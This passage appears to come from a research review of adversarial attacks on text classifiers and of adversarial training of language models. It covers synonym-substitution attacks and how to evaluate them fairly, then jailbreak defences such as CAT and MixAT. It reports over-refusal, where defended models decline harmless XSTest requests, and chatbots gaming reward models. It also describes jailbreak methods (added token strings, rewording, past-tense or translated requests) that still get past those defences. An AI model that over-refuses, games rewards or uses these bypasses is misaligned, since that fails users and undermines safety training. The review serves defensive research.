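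Yoo and Qi came close to running such a test. They took their training synonyms from counter-fitted vectors and attacked with PWWS, which uses WordNet, and PSO, which uses HowNet. On IMDB, the success rate against BERT fell by 17 points for PWWS and 27 for PSO, so training on one list can give considerable protection against another. On short film reviews, the rate for PWWS fell by less than 2 points. The method didn't do much better there against TextFooler, which takes its synonyms from the same kind of vectors used in training, so mismatched lists aren't the main reason for the small gain.

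A defender who doesn't know the list could try to cover every plausible synonym, but a longer list can weaken the defence. SEM became less robust when its groups grew too wide. In interval bound propagation, each additional synonym can enlarge the box but never shrink it. In the example above, the box around "terrible" and "horrific" alone has a lowest gap of 0.1, which certifies the text. Adding "awful" lowers the gap to −0.1 and loses the certificate, even though "awful" helps the attacker less than "horrific" does.

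## Whether the attacks are a fair test of robustness

All the scores compared so far count a mistake whenever an attack changes the classifier's answer. But the new answer is a mistake only if the original label is still correct for the altered text. If the attack has changed the meaning so that the label no longer applies, the score understates the classifier's robustness. A score can also overstate robustness when an attack fails because it searched poorly.

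### Are the replacements synonyms?

WordNet lists a word's synonyms separately for each sense. "Recommend" can mean to express a good opinion of something, with the synonym "commend", or to push for something, with the synonyms "urge" and "advocate". PWWS merges the lists, so its candidates for replacing "recommend" in the review "I highly recommend it" include "urge", which doesn't fit.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, measured how often attacks replace a word with a synonym that fits its sense in the sentence. They took 4,140 news items that the PWWS attack had altered to fool a BERT classifier, and used software to identify the sense of each replaced word. Of 26,600 replacements, about 20% were synonyms in the right sense, 75% were synonyms in a different sense, and 4% were other forms of the same word, such as another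 tense.

The 75% figure is probably too high. Tools that identify word senses make mistakes, and WordNet's sense distinctions are so fine that a synonym listed under a neighbouring sense can still fit the sentence. Even so, many of the replacements are clearly not synonyms in context.

Other sources of candidates did worse by this standard. Chiang and Lee found that a word's 30 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted vectors included, on average, 0.22 synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 in a different sense. For BERT's top 30 predictions for a hidden word, the averages were 0.08 and 0.36. About 27 to 29 of the 30 candidates were not synonyms, antonyms or forms of the original word. Chiang and Lee call most of these unrelated, but they did not ask people to judge them, and WordNet's short lists leave out some usable near-synonyms.

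Attacks filter their candidate substitutions, but the filters are weak. A threshold on word similarity was good at removing antonyms and random words, but little better than guessing at separating synonyms with the right sense from those with the wrong one. The Universal Sentence Encoder gave texts with antonyms about the same similarity scores as texts with synonyms. Meeting the minimum score of 0.84 that Li, Xu and colleagues required is therefore weak evidence that a text has kept its meaning.

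### How people read the altered texts

Jin and colleagues asked people to label texts altered by TextFooler. These labels matched those of the original texts in 92% of cases for short film reviews and 85% for textual entailment. Later studies with more participants or stricter questions were less favourable.

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) showed people single replacements with a few words of context and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, whether each change preserved the meaning. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) instead had 378 participants label original and altered reviews of up to 50 words as positive or negative. The table combines the two studies. BAE is another attack that takes its candidate replacements from BERT.

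| Attack | Swaps rated above 5 ("somewhat agree") | Altered reviews given the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | 85.9% |
| PWWS | 13% | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 7% | 71.1% |
| BAE | 3% | 55.4% |
| Original reviews | – | 88.8% |

The studies rank the attacks in the same order but suggest very different conclusions about TextFooler. Most of its word swaps change the meaning, yet people label the altered reviews almost as accurately as the originals. A poor synonym often leaves the sentiment intact. For example, "I highly urge it" is bad English but still sounds like praise, so a classifier that labels it negative is wrong.

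This makes TextFooler a reasonably fair test of a sentiment classifier. BERT-Attack is less fair, because people mislabelled 29% of the altered texts that fooled the classifier, compared with 11% of the originals.

Imprecise substitutions matter more in tasks that depend on exact meaning. In *AdvExpander* (2020), people judged question pairs that TextFooler had altered, and only 71.5% of their labels were correct. Most of the errors came from poor synonyms, such as "mechanised" for "mechanical" in "mechanical engineer".

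Hauser and colleagues estimate that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning. They count a text as valid only if every word swap in it is valid, so they multiply the probabilities for each swap. If each swap has a 24% chance of being valid, a text with two swaps has a 6% chance, and a text with three has a 1.4% chance.

The multiplication assumes that the swaps are independent, as Hauser and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that the true share of valid texts is probably even lower, since readers are less likely to accept several changes than one. But good swaps may cluster in certain texts, which would raise the share. If each swap had a 48% chance of being good in half the texts and no chance in the other half, the average would still be 24%, but 11.5% of texts with two swaps would be valid instead of 6%.

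Fooling the classifier may not be enough for an attacker. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that spam or fake news also has to convince a human reader. Their participants suspected a computer had altered 60% of the adversarial reviews, compared with 21% of the originals.

### What invalid texts do to a score

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, by John Morris, Eli Lifland and colleagues, gives an example in which the original label no longer fits the altered text. TextFooler changed a film review's praise from "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT's classification changed from positive to negative. A reader would probably agree with BERT, but the test counts the negative classification as an error.

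In the earlier example of 100 texts, an attack changed 63 of 90 correct answers and left accuracy under attack at 27%. Suppose the texts are reviews, and 20 of the 63 were altered so much that the new label is correct. The attack then found only 43 real errors, and accuracy under attack could be as high as 47%. It could be lower than 47%, because an attack limited to valid texts might still have succeeded on some of those 20 reviews.

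If a defence makes the classifier keep its original answer on exactly those 20 reviews, the score rises from 27% to 47%, but the whole gain comes from treating "baffling" as if it meant "riveting". Counting invalid texts as failures therefore raises a defence's score for ignoring differences in meaning. Synonym-based defences are especially prone to this problem if their lists contain the same poor synonyms as the attacker's.

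Comparing a defence with its base model removes this error only if the attack produces invalid texts equally often against both. It may not, because an attack has to search further to fool the defended model and may end up using worse replacements.

### The stricter attack of Morris and colleagues

Morris and colleagues asked people to rate whether an attack's changes preserved a passage's meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 means "agree". TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues averaged 2.70. Earlier studies had asked whether the original and altered texts were similar, and Morris and colleagues argue that people may say yes whenever only a few words differ.

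They then built a stricter version of TextFooler with the same search. It requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between swapped words and 0.98 between sentences, and it runs a grammar checker. They chose these thresholds so that people would agree, on average, that the meaning was preserved. The table shows the attack success rate against an undefended BERT:

| Dataset | TextFooler | Stricter version |
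|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (entailment) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI (entailment) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

On IMDB, an undefended BERT keeps 86% of its correct answers under the stricter attack, so a defence has little room to improve on it. A defence's 20-point advantage under ordinary TextFooler may come largely from resisting altered texts that the stricter attack would not allow.

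Most of the drop in the attack's success rate comes from the word-similarity threshold. When Morris and colleagues removed only that threshold, the success rate on IMDB rose from 13.9% to 87.1%. Removing only the sentence threshold raised it to 45.0%, and removing only the grammar checker raised it to 15.0%.

Hauser and colleagues object that these thresholds are too strict, because people also accepted some swaps with lower similarity scores. They tried a looser limit of 0.5 on word similarity. On AG news, this cut PWWS's success rate from 65% to 16% and BERT-Attack's from 79% to 21%. The success rate for attacks that use every valid swap and no invalid ones is unknown, but it probably lies between the rates under the strict thresholds and the rates usually reported.

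The stricter attack doesn't guarantee good English either. Chiang and Lee found that it often just changes the form of a verb, because high thresholds favour other forms of the same word. When they put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into correct news items, the grammar checker reported only 0.97 errors. Some of the remaining attacks still expose real mistakes. In the review "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", replacing "film" with "films" changed BERT's answer from negative to positive.

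Morris and colleagues also tested data augmentation as a defence against both versions of the attack. They added adversarial texts from one version or the other to the training set of short film reviews, trained BERT with five random seeds, and attacked it again. Neither set of texts changed BERT's robustness significantly, so the defence failed on these reviews even with better texts and a fairer attack, although the stricter version supplied only 825 texts.

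### Human checks in 2025 and 2026

Recent attacks still often fail to preserve a text's meaning. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes an attack that deletes words or replaces them with a language model's suggestions. Human judges found that 7% of its altered texts preserved the meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. All the texts came from a fact-checking dataset, and 96% of them were aimed at an adversarially trained RoBERTa network. This fits the idea that attacks produce worse texts against defended networks, but the judges saw too few texts aimed at undefended networks to compare the two.

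*AtomEval* (2026) examines attacks on fact verification in which the attacker rewords the claim and leaves the evidence unchanged. For most of these attacks, the success rate is much lower when only rewrites that make the same claim are counted. Some classifiers that seemed highly vulnerable looked much less so once invalid rewrites were excluded. These attacks can reword whole claims, so the effect may differ in size for word substitution.

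### How voting hides progress from the attacker

Invalid texts make classifiers look too weak, but a defence can also look too strong by hampering the attack's search. SAFER's voting had this effect, adding 47 points to its accuracy under TextFooler on AG News.

Suppose SAFER classifies 100 random versions of a news item, and the correct class leads by between 1 and 2 in the logits in each. A swap that lowers every lead by 0.3 lowers the average lead by the same amount, so an attacker who sees the averaged logits can tell that the swap helped. If the attacker sees only the vote, the result is still 100 to 0. Four such swaps would change some of the votes, but TextFooler rejects the first one because the score hasn't fallen. It can try every word this way without finding a swap to keep, and the test then counts the text as a success for the defence.

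If this explanation is right, voting should add most when the random versions resemble each other and nearly always agree. RanMASK's figures fit this. When it hid 5% of the words, voting added about as much as it did for SAFER. When it hid 90%, the versions differed far more, and voting added only 10 points, from 37.9% to 47.9%.

These figures all come from the TextFooler results, which match the main results of Li, Xu and colleagues wherever the two overlap. The TextBugger column, also in the voting comparison, is unreliable. Its values for the base model and for RanMASK at 90% are the ones the main results give for BERT-Attack, and its value for RanMASK at 5% with averaged logits is the same as SAFER's.

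Voting might still protect a real system that shows its users only the votes. Testing this requires an attack that uses only the predicted class. Li, Xu and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the literature lacked effective attacks on voting. Researchers have since developed attacks that use only the predicted class, and *LBA* (2026) compares five of them on an undefended BERT with small query budgets. Running these attacks on SAFER would be a better test than running TextFooler.

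### Limits on words and queries

Some attacks replace every word in a text if the number of replacements isn't limited. A limit makes the test more realistic, but it also affects how large a defence's advantage appears. Suppose an attack must replace eight words in a 200-word review to fool the undefended model and 30 to fool the defended one. With a limit of 10%, or 20 words, the attack fools only the undefended model. With a limit of 30% it fools both, and with a limit of 3% it fools neither.

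When TextFooler attacked BERT on IMDB reviews, data augmentation raised accuracy by only 1.5 points in the experiment by Si and colleagues, whose attacks often replaced a large share of a review's words. It raised accuracy by nearly 9 points in the comparison by Li, Xu and colleagues, who capped that share at 10%. The cap probably explains much of the difference, though other settings also varied.

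Limiting how many words an attack can change is a weak guarantee of validity. Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the share of changed words and whether people gave a review the correct label. But people found reviews with more changes less clear and more suspicious.

The query limits in the comparison by Li, Xu and colleagues were generous for greedy attacks, which averaged at most 662 queries on news items, against a limit of 2,200 for an item of average length. But the limits made slower searches ineffective, so the comparison left out the genetic attack and PSO. Their omission probably mattered little for an undefended network. When Morris and colleagues ran genetic and greedy searches under the same constraints on short film reviews, the genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of texts with 3,226 queries, and the greedy search on 91.1% with 77.

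Stopping an attack early may make a defended network look more robust than it is. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) describes a test on a network that scores how well documents match a search query. Adversarial training seemed to reduce the attack's success rate much more with a smaller attack budget than with a larger one. The smaller budget allowed 64 variants per step for up to 128 steps, and the larger one allowed 256 variants per step for up to 512 steps, or 16 times as many variants in total. The attacks were not synonym swaps, but the same thing could happen in any test that stops an attack early.

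### Attacks adapted to the defence

An adaptive attack takes account of how a defence works. For an overconfident network, this means rescaling the logits before searching for swaps. Raina and colleagues did this for three DeBERTa networks, all trained with the gradient normalisation that makes a network overconfident. The table shows percentage accuracy on short film reviews, before and after the attacker rescaled the logits:

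| Training | TextFooler | PWWS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.2 → 18.8 | 53.0 → 21.4 |
| PGD | 58.0 → 17.7 | 64.5 → 25.2 |
| ASCC | 54.3 → 15.1 | 64.0 → 23.5 |

Before rescaling, PGD and ASCC seem to score 7 to 11 points above ordinary training. After rescaling, both score below ordinary training under TextFooler and only 2 to 4 points above it under PWWS. ASCC builds its training from synonyms, so that approach does not prevent the illusion of robustness.

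The adaptation can fail if the temperature is poorly chosen. Raina and colleagues also made a network extremely underconfident, with probabilities close to 50% for both classes. Its accuracy under an attack that uses misspellings rose from 20.1% to 32.2%. When they chose the temperature that best fitted ordinary texts, accuracy under attack fell only to 31.5%. When they instead searched for the temperature at which the attack did most damage, it fell to 22.0%. A tester who tried only the simpler method would have wrongly concluded that the network had gained 11 points of robustness.

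An attacker can rescale the logits even if a system shows only probabilities. The logarithms of the probabilities equal the logits minus a constant, which has no effect on the softmax. Rounding can prevent this, because an attacker can't recover a difference that the system has rounded away.

Attacks on defences that add random noise need a different adaptation. An attacker can submit each candidate several times and average the scores. Averaging 16 submissions cuts the noise to a quarter but uses 16 queries per candidate. Under a limit of 2,200 queries, the attacker could test only 137 candidates in a 44-word news item, or about three per word. A query limit chosen for ordinary attacks can therefore protect a random defence from the attack best suited to defeating it.

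FreeLB++ uses no voting or random noise when it classifies a text, so its scores don't have those problems. But Li, Xu and colleagues report no test with rescaled logits, so overconfidence could still account for part of its advantage. When Li, Zhou and colleagues tested FreeLB++ on AG News, it beat the base model by 44 points under TextFooler but only 11 under T-PGD, which uses the network's own gradients.

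## Whether robustness to one kind of change carries over to others

A defender must choose what to train against before knowing what an attacker will do. An attacker who can't fool a classifier with near-synonyms can misspell words, reword the whole text or insert a sentence. Training on perturbed embeddings always depends on protection against shifted vectors carrying over to changes in real words. Recent studies have tested how far protection extends, mostly on networks larger than BERT and mostly with changes other than word swaps.

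### Models that score texts

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin compared several kinds of training against several kinds of attack. Their models give each text a score instead of a class:

- A retriever turns a search query and each passage into vectors and scores the passage by the cosine between them. Theirs is the size of BERT.
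- A reranker reads the query and one passage together and scores the passage's relevance. They built theirs on Qwen3, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters.
- A reward model scores how good a response to a prompt is, and developers use the scores to train chatbots. They built theirs on Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters.

Tamber and colleagues attacked each model with simple edits (misspelled, repeated or reordered words) and with two kinds of word swap. One uses gradients to pick the new word and often produces nonsense. The other takes its candidates from a language model, as BERT-Attack does. These attacks edit an irrelevant passage until it ranks first, or a rejected response until it outscores the preferred one. They also inserted unrelated sentences into good texts and counted how often the score rose.

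For embedding perturbation, they took a single PGD step from a random start and trained on the original and shifted texts. For simple edits, gradient-guided swaps and inserted sentences, they made an altered version $x'$ of each text $x$ and added a penalty to the loss,

$$\max\big(0,\; s(x') - s(x)\big)^2 ,$$

where $s$ is the score. If an edit raises a score from 1.2 to 1.7, the penalty is 0.25, and if it lowers the score, the penalty is zero. They also trained models to give paraphrases similar scores, and combined all the methods except paraphrasing.

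### Which training helped against which attack

The table shows the average number of edits an attack needed (higher is better) and the share of inserted sentences that raised the score (lower is better). A failed attack counts as 512 edits, the limit.

| Training | Reranker, gradient swaps | Reranker, language-model swaps | Reranker, inserted sentences | Reward model, gradient swaps | Reward model, language-model swaps | Reward model, inserted sentences |
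|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 61.8 | 87.6 | 21.1% | 93.8 | 48.6 | 2.33% |
| Embedding perturbation | 76.2 | 90.9 | 20.1% | 123 | 65.8 | 1.99% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 178 | 111 | 21.8% | 258 | 76.2 | 2.04% |
| Simple edits | 106 | 115 | 23.0% | 176 | 71.4 | 1.79% |
| Inserted text | 52.4 | 82.5 | 0.20% | 142 | 73.5 | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 55.4 | 87.5 | 21.1% | 118 | 61.3 | 2.23% |
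| Combination | 151 | 116 | 0.32% | 272 | 83.1 | 0.03% |

Training the reranker on one kind of edit also protected it against another, but less strongly. Training on gradient-guided swaps nearly tripled the number of edits that the same attack needed, but raised the number for language-model swaps by only 27%. Training on simple edits raised the number for language-model swaps slightly more, by 31%, although simple edits use no gradients and are mostly misspellings.

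Embedding perturbation had a similar but smaller effect. Against language-model swaps, it raised the number of edits by 4% for the reranker, 7% for the retriever and 35% for the reward model. But Tamber and colleagues chose the norm bound that gave the lowest loss on ordinary held-out texts, which favours small perturbations. The retriever's bound was about 0.004, several hundred times smaller than the average distance between two words in BERT, so the experiment doesn't test perturbations as large as those of FreeLB++.

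Training on simple edits, gradient-guided swaps or embedding perturbations did not reliably help against inserted sentences. On the retriever, embedding perturbation lowered the success rate of inserted sentences from 31.2% to 28.2% and gradient-guided swaps lowered it to 30.2%, while training on inserted text lowered it to 10.2%. On the reranker, training on simple edits or gradient-guided swaps slightly raised the rate. An inserted sentence makes the text longer, so shifting the embeddings of the original words can't reproduce it, however large the shift. Training on inserted text made the reranker slightly easier to attack with swaps, but it helped the reward model against swaps more than embedding perturbation did, so whether robustness carries over depends on the model.

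The swaps in this study also represent synonym substitution poorly, because the attack doesn't have to preserve meaning. In one example, the query is whether caffeine is a narcotic, and the attack starts from a passage about trees. After 128 swaps, the passage includes a claim that people "lose consciousness by sufficient coffee poisoning". A reader might agree that it is now more relevant to the query. This helps explain why language-model swaps still succeeded more than 90% of the time against every model in the table.

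The combined training also gave some protection against a problem it didn't include. When developers train a chatbot to maximise a reward model's score, the chatbot can learn to write poor responses that score well. Tamber and colleagues trained chatbots with 8 billion parameters using either an ordinary reward model or one with combined training, and another language model judged the answers. The chatbots trained with the more robust reward model won about 46% of comparisons and lost 39% to 43%. This gain is modest, and the experiment doesn't show which of the four training methods produced it.

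### Continuous training of generative models

Developers train generative language models to refuse harmful requests. An attacker may try to get around this by rewording the request or by adding a string of tokens found through a search. Adversarial training teaches the model to refuse these altered requests too, but finding them is slow. One such method took 128 hours of GPU time for a model with 7 billion parameters.

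Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, avoided the search by perturbing the embeddings of the request. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), minimises

$$-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(\tilde y \mid X+\delta^*)}{p_\theta(y \mid X+\delta^*)}\right] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)\big] .$$

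$X$ stands for the embeddings of a harmful request, $y$ for a harmful answer and $\tilde y$ for a safe one. The perturbation $\delta^*$ makes the harmful answer as likely as possible. The first term trains the model to favor the safe answer despite this perturbation, and the second trains it on ordinary questions $x_u$ and answers $y_u$ so that it stays useful. The weight $\alpha$ balances the two terms.

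The norm bound applies to each token separately, whereas Miyato and colleagues applied theirs to the whole text. With a bound of 0.05 per token, the total perturbation of a 100-token request can reach 0.05 × √100 = 0.5.

Xhonneux and colleagues tested five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and reported that the models resisted attacks that use real text much better, without becoming less useful. Later work extended the approach to hidden states, the vectors that a network computes in its inner layers.

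In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) applied CAT to six models and attacked them with 100 harmful requests, submitting each altered request five times. The table shows the attack success rate before and after CAT for one attack that adds tokens (GCG) and one that repeatedly rewords the request (PAIR). The last column shows the percentage of ordinary answers that a judge preferred to those of an older reference model.

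| Model | Added tokens | Rewording | Answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6 → 12.6 | 64.4 → 7.8 | 76.9 → 36.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6 → 7.4 | 56.0 → 12.2 | 91.0 → 15.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0 → 23.6 | 24.2 → 13.4 | 86.7 → 67.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2 → 3.4 | 41.8 → 5.0 | 86.0 → 45.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2 → 20.6 | 46.2 → 15.2 | 91.1 → 77.1 |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8 → 18.0 | 21.0 → 4.4 | 64.0 → 41.8 |

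CAT lowered the attack success rate in 35 of the 36 combinations of six attacks and six models, although its training included no altered text. The models also became much worse at answering ordinary questions, which contradicts the earlier report that they stayed useful. Mistral's robustness to added tokens improved more than any other model's, but its quality also dropped the most.

### Combining shifted embeddings with real rewordings

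Dékány, Balauca and colleagues found larger gaps in CAT's protection. Their method, *MixAT* (2025), rewords harmful requests and then perturbs the embeddings of the new wording in half of the training batches. In the other half, it perturbs the embeddings of the original requests.

They compared it with CAT and with training on rewordings alone. The table shows attack success rates on 40 requests, so each request counts for 2.5 percentage points. "Fixed rewording" applies a set of persuasion strategies, the same method that produced the training texts. "Any attack" counts a request if at least one of seven tests produced a harmful answer. XSTest contains harmless requests that a model may mistake for harmful ones, and the last column gives the share of these that the model answered.

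| Model and training | Added tokens | Fixed rewording | Repeated rewording | Any attack | XSTest, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, base model | 85.0% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 12.5% | 25.0% | 55.0% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| Zephyr-7B, rewordings | 55.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Zephyr-7B, MixAT | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base model | 70.0% | 57.5% | 82.5% | 100% | 99.2% |
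| Qwen2.5-14B, CAT | 5.0% | 30.0% | 72.5% | 92.5% | 52.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rewordings | 67.5% | 10.0% | 50.0% | 85.0% | 71.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MixAT | 5.0% | 0% | 7.5% | 15.0% | 40.4% |

CAT protected well against added tokens but poorly against repeated rewording, and training on rewordings did the reverse. With either method alone, an attacker who could choose between the two attacks could still succeed on most requests.

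The starting point of the perturbation also matters. On Zephyr, a variant trained on rewordings and on perturbed requests separately left 22.5% of requests open to attack, compared with 15.0% for MixAT, a difference of three requests. Dékány and colleagues found a larger effect when they prepared all the adversarial texts in advance on the base model. On a Llama 3 model, the share of requests for which any attack succeeded rose from 25% to 52.5%. Research on text classifiers had likewise found that adversarial texts work better when they are made against the current network.

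MixAT still has gaps, and a Qwen2.5-14B model trained with it refused about 60% of the harmless XSTest requests. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) report that adversarially trained models remain vulnerable to changes as simple as putting a request in the past tense or translating it. They blame training sets that cover too little of the range of ordinary requests. To address this, they generate varied requests with a second language model and apply continuous training to them, and they report much higher robustness than earlier methods.

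Protection from adversarial training can also extend to longer attacks of the same kind. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 result that training on added strings protects against strings whose length grows with the square of the training length.

### A theory of carry-over

Fu and Wang also tried to explain why shifted embeddings should protect against real text. They analysed a linear transformer, a simplified network that receives $N$ solved examples of a linear regression problem and predicts the answer to a new one. Training shifts the embeddings of the examples by up to ε each. The attacker changes $M$ of the examples themselves, before the embedding step, by up to ρ each. They prove that the expected error under attack is at most of the order of

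$$\left(1+\frac{M\rho^2}{N^2}\right)\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}$$

plus a constant. The numbers $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest.

Suppose the matrix has two singular values, both equal to 1, and the attacker changes 5 of 10 examples by 2 each. The expression is then 2.4 without adversarial training, 1.2 with ε = 1 and 0.14 with ε = 2. A larger perturbation in training therefore gives a better guarantee against changes made outside the embedding space.

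With ε = 0.05, the value Fu and Wang used on real models, the expression stays at 2.4 to three decimal places. The theorem predicts a noticeable benefit only if ε is comparable to the smallest singular value. The singular values also depend on training, and if they grew in proportion to ε, the bound wouldn't fall. Miyato and colleagues addressed this problem by normalising their embeddings.

The theorem is even less informative about synonyms. It assumes an attacker who can change an input by any small amount, but a word swap moves the input from one fixed point to another. To compare their network with a real one, Fu and Wang represent each token as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Every swap then moves the input the same distance, √2, whether the new word is a synonym or an antonym.

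They derived a new method from the theorem, which penalises differences between the singular values. On Vicuna, it raised the share of preferred answers from 36.7% to 65.1%, while the success rate of attacks that add tokens rose from 12.6% to 16.4%. However, they also cut the weight α on the safety term from 0.5 to 0.1, which alone could explain the better answers. Changing the strength of the new penalty made little consistent difference, so the experiment only weakly supports the theory.

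### What refusal adds to the evidence

The results for CAT are the best evidence that robustness to one kind of change carries over to others. A reworded request can differ from the original in almost every token, far beyond a shift of 0.05 per token, yet CAT cut the success rate of rewording by 45% to 88% on Fu and Wang's six models. Training on small shifts can evidently change how a network responds to texts well outside the norm bound.

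A generative model can resist attacks by refusing more requests, which a text classifier cannot do. After CAT, Zephyr answered only half of the harmless XSTest requests. A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero without having learned which changes preserve meaning. A review classifier that answered "negative" more often would be harder to fool on negative reviews but would do worse on positive ones. Fewer successful attacks on a chatbot are therefore weak evidence that a classifier would resist synonym swaps.

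### Large language models under word substitution

A developer can turn a large language model into a classifier by replacing its last layer with one that outputs a logit for each class, then fine-tuning the model on labelled texts. The other method, described in *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), needs no training. The model receives an instruction and a text and answers in words, and a program maps the answer to a class.

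*Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024) reports attack success rates between 30% and 78% for twenty widely used earlier classifiers, with TextFooler and PWWS succeeding most often. In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) extended such tests to Llama, OPT and T5 on five classification tasks, using an attack that needs access to the network's parameters. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, write that this study found larger models somewhat more robust to word substitution.

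Howe and colleagues fine-tuned classifiers with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters and attacked them by adding tokens to the end of the text rather than replacing words. On IMDB reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest classifier and less than 20% of the time against one with about 12 billion parameters. On spam, a classifier with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. The protection from adversarial training often carried over better to a new kind of attack in larger classifiers.

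Larger models were also not consistently more robust when Tamber and colleagues attacked three existing reward models with word substitutions proposed by a language model. As far as the researchers knew, none of the models had undergone adversarial training. The attack needed an average of 111 edits against the 1-billion-parameter model, 180 against the 3-billion-parameter model and 118 against the 8-billion-parameter model.

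Few studies appear to compare large models directly with and without embedding-perturbation training. The closest comparison on classification-style tasks is an experiment by Abouzaid and colleagues with FreeLB on Llama 3. Its results were mixed, and it counted word swaps and misspellings together. Tamber and colleagues found that the same kind of training lowered the success rate of language-model swaps against the Llama reward model only from 99.3% to 98.0%. They didn't test swaps drawn from a synonym list, which they acknowledge as a limitation.
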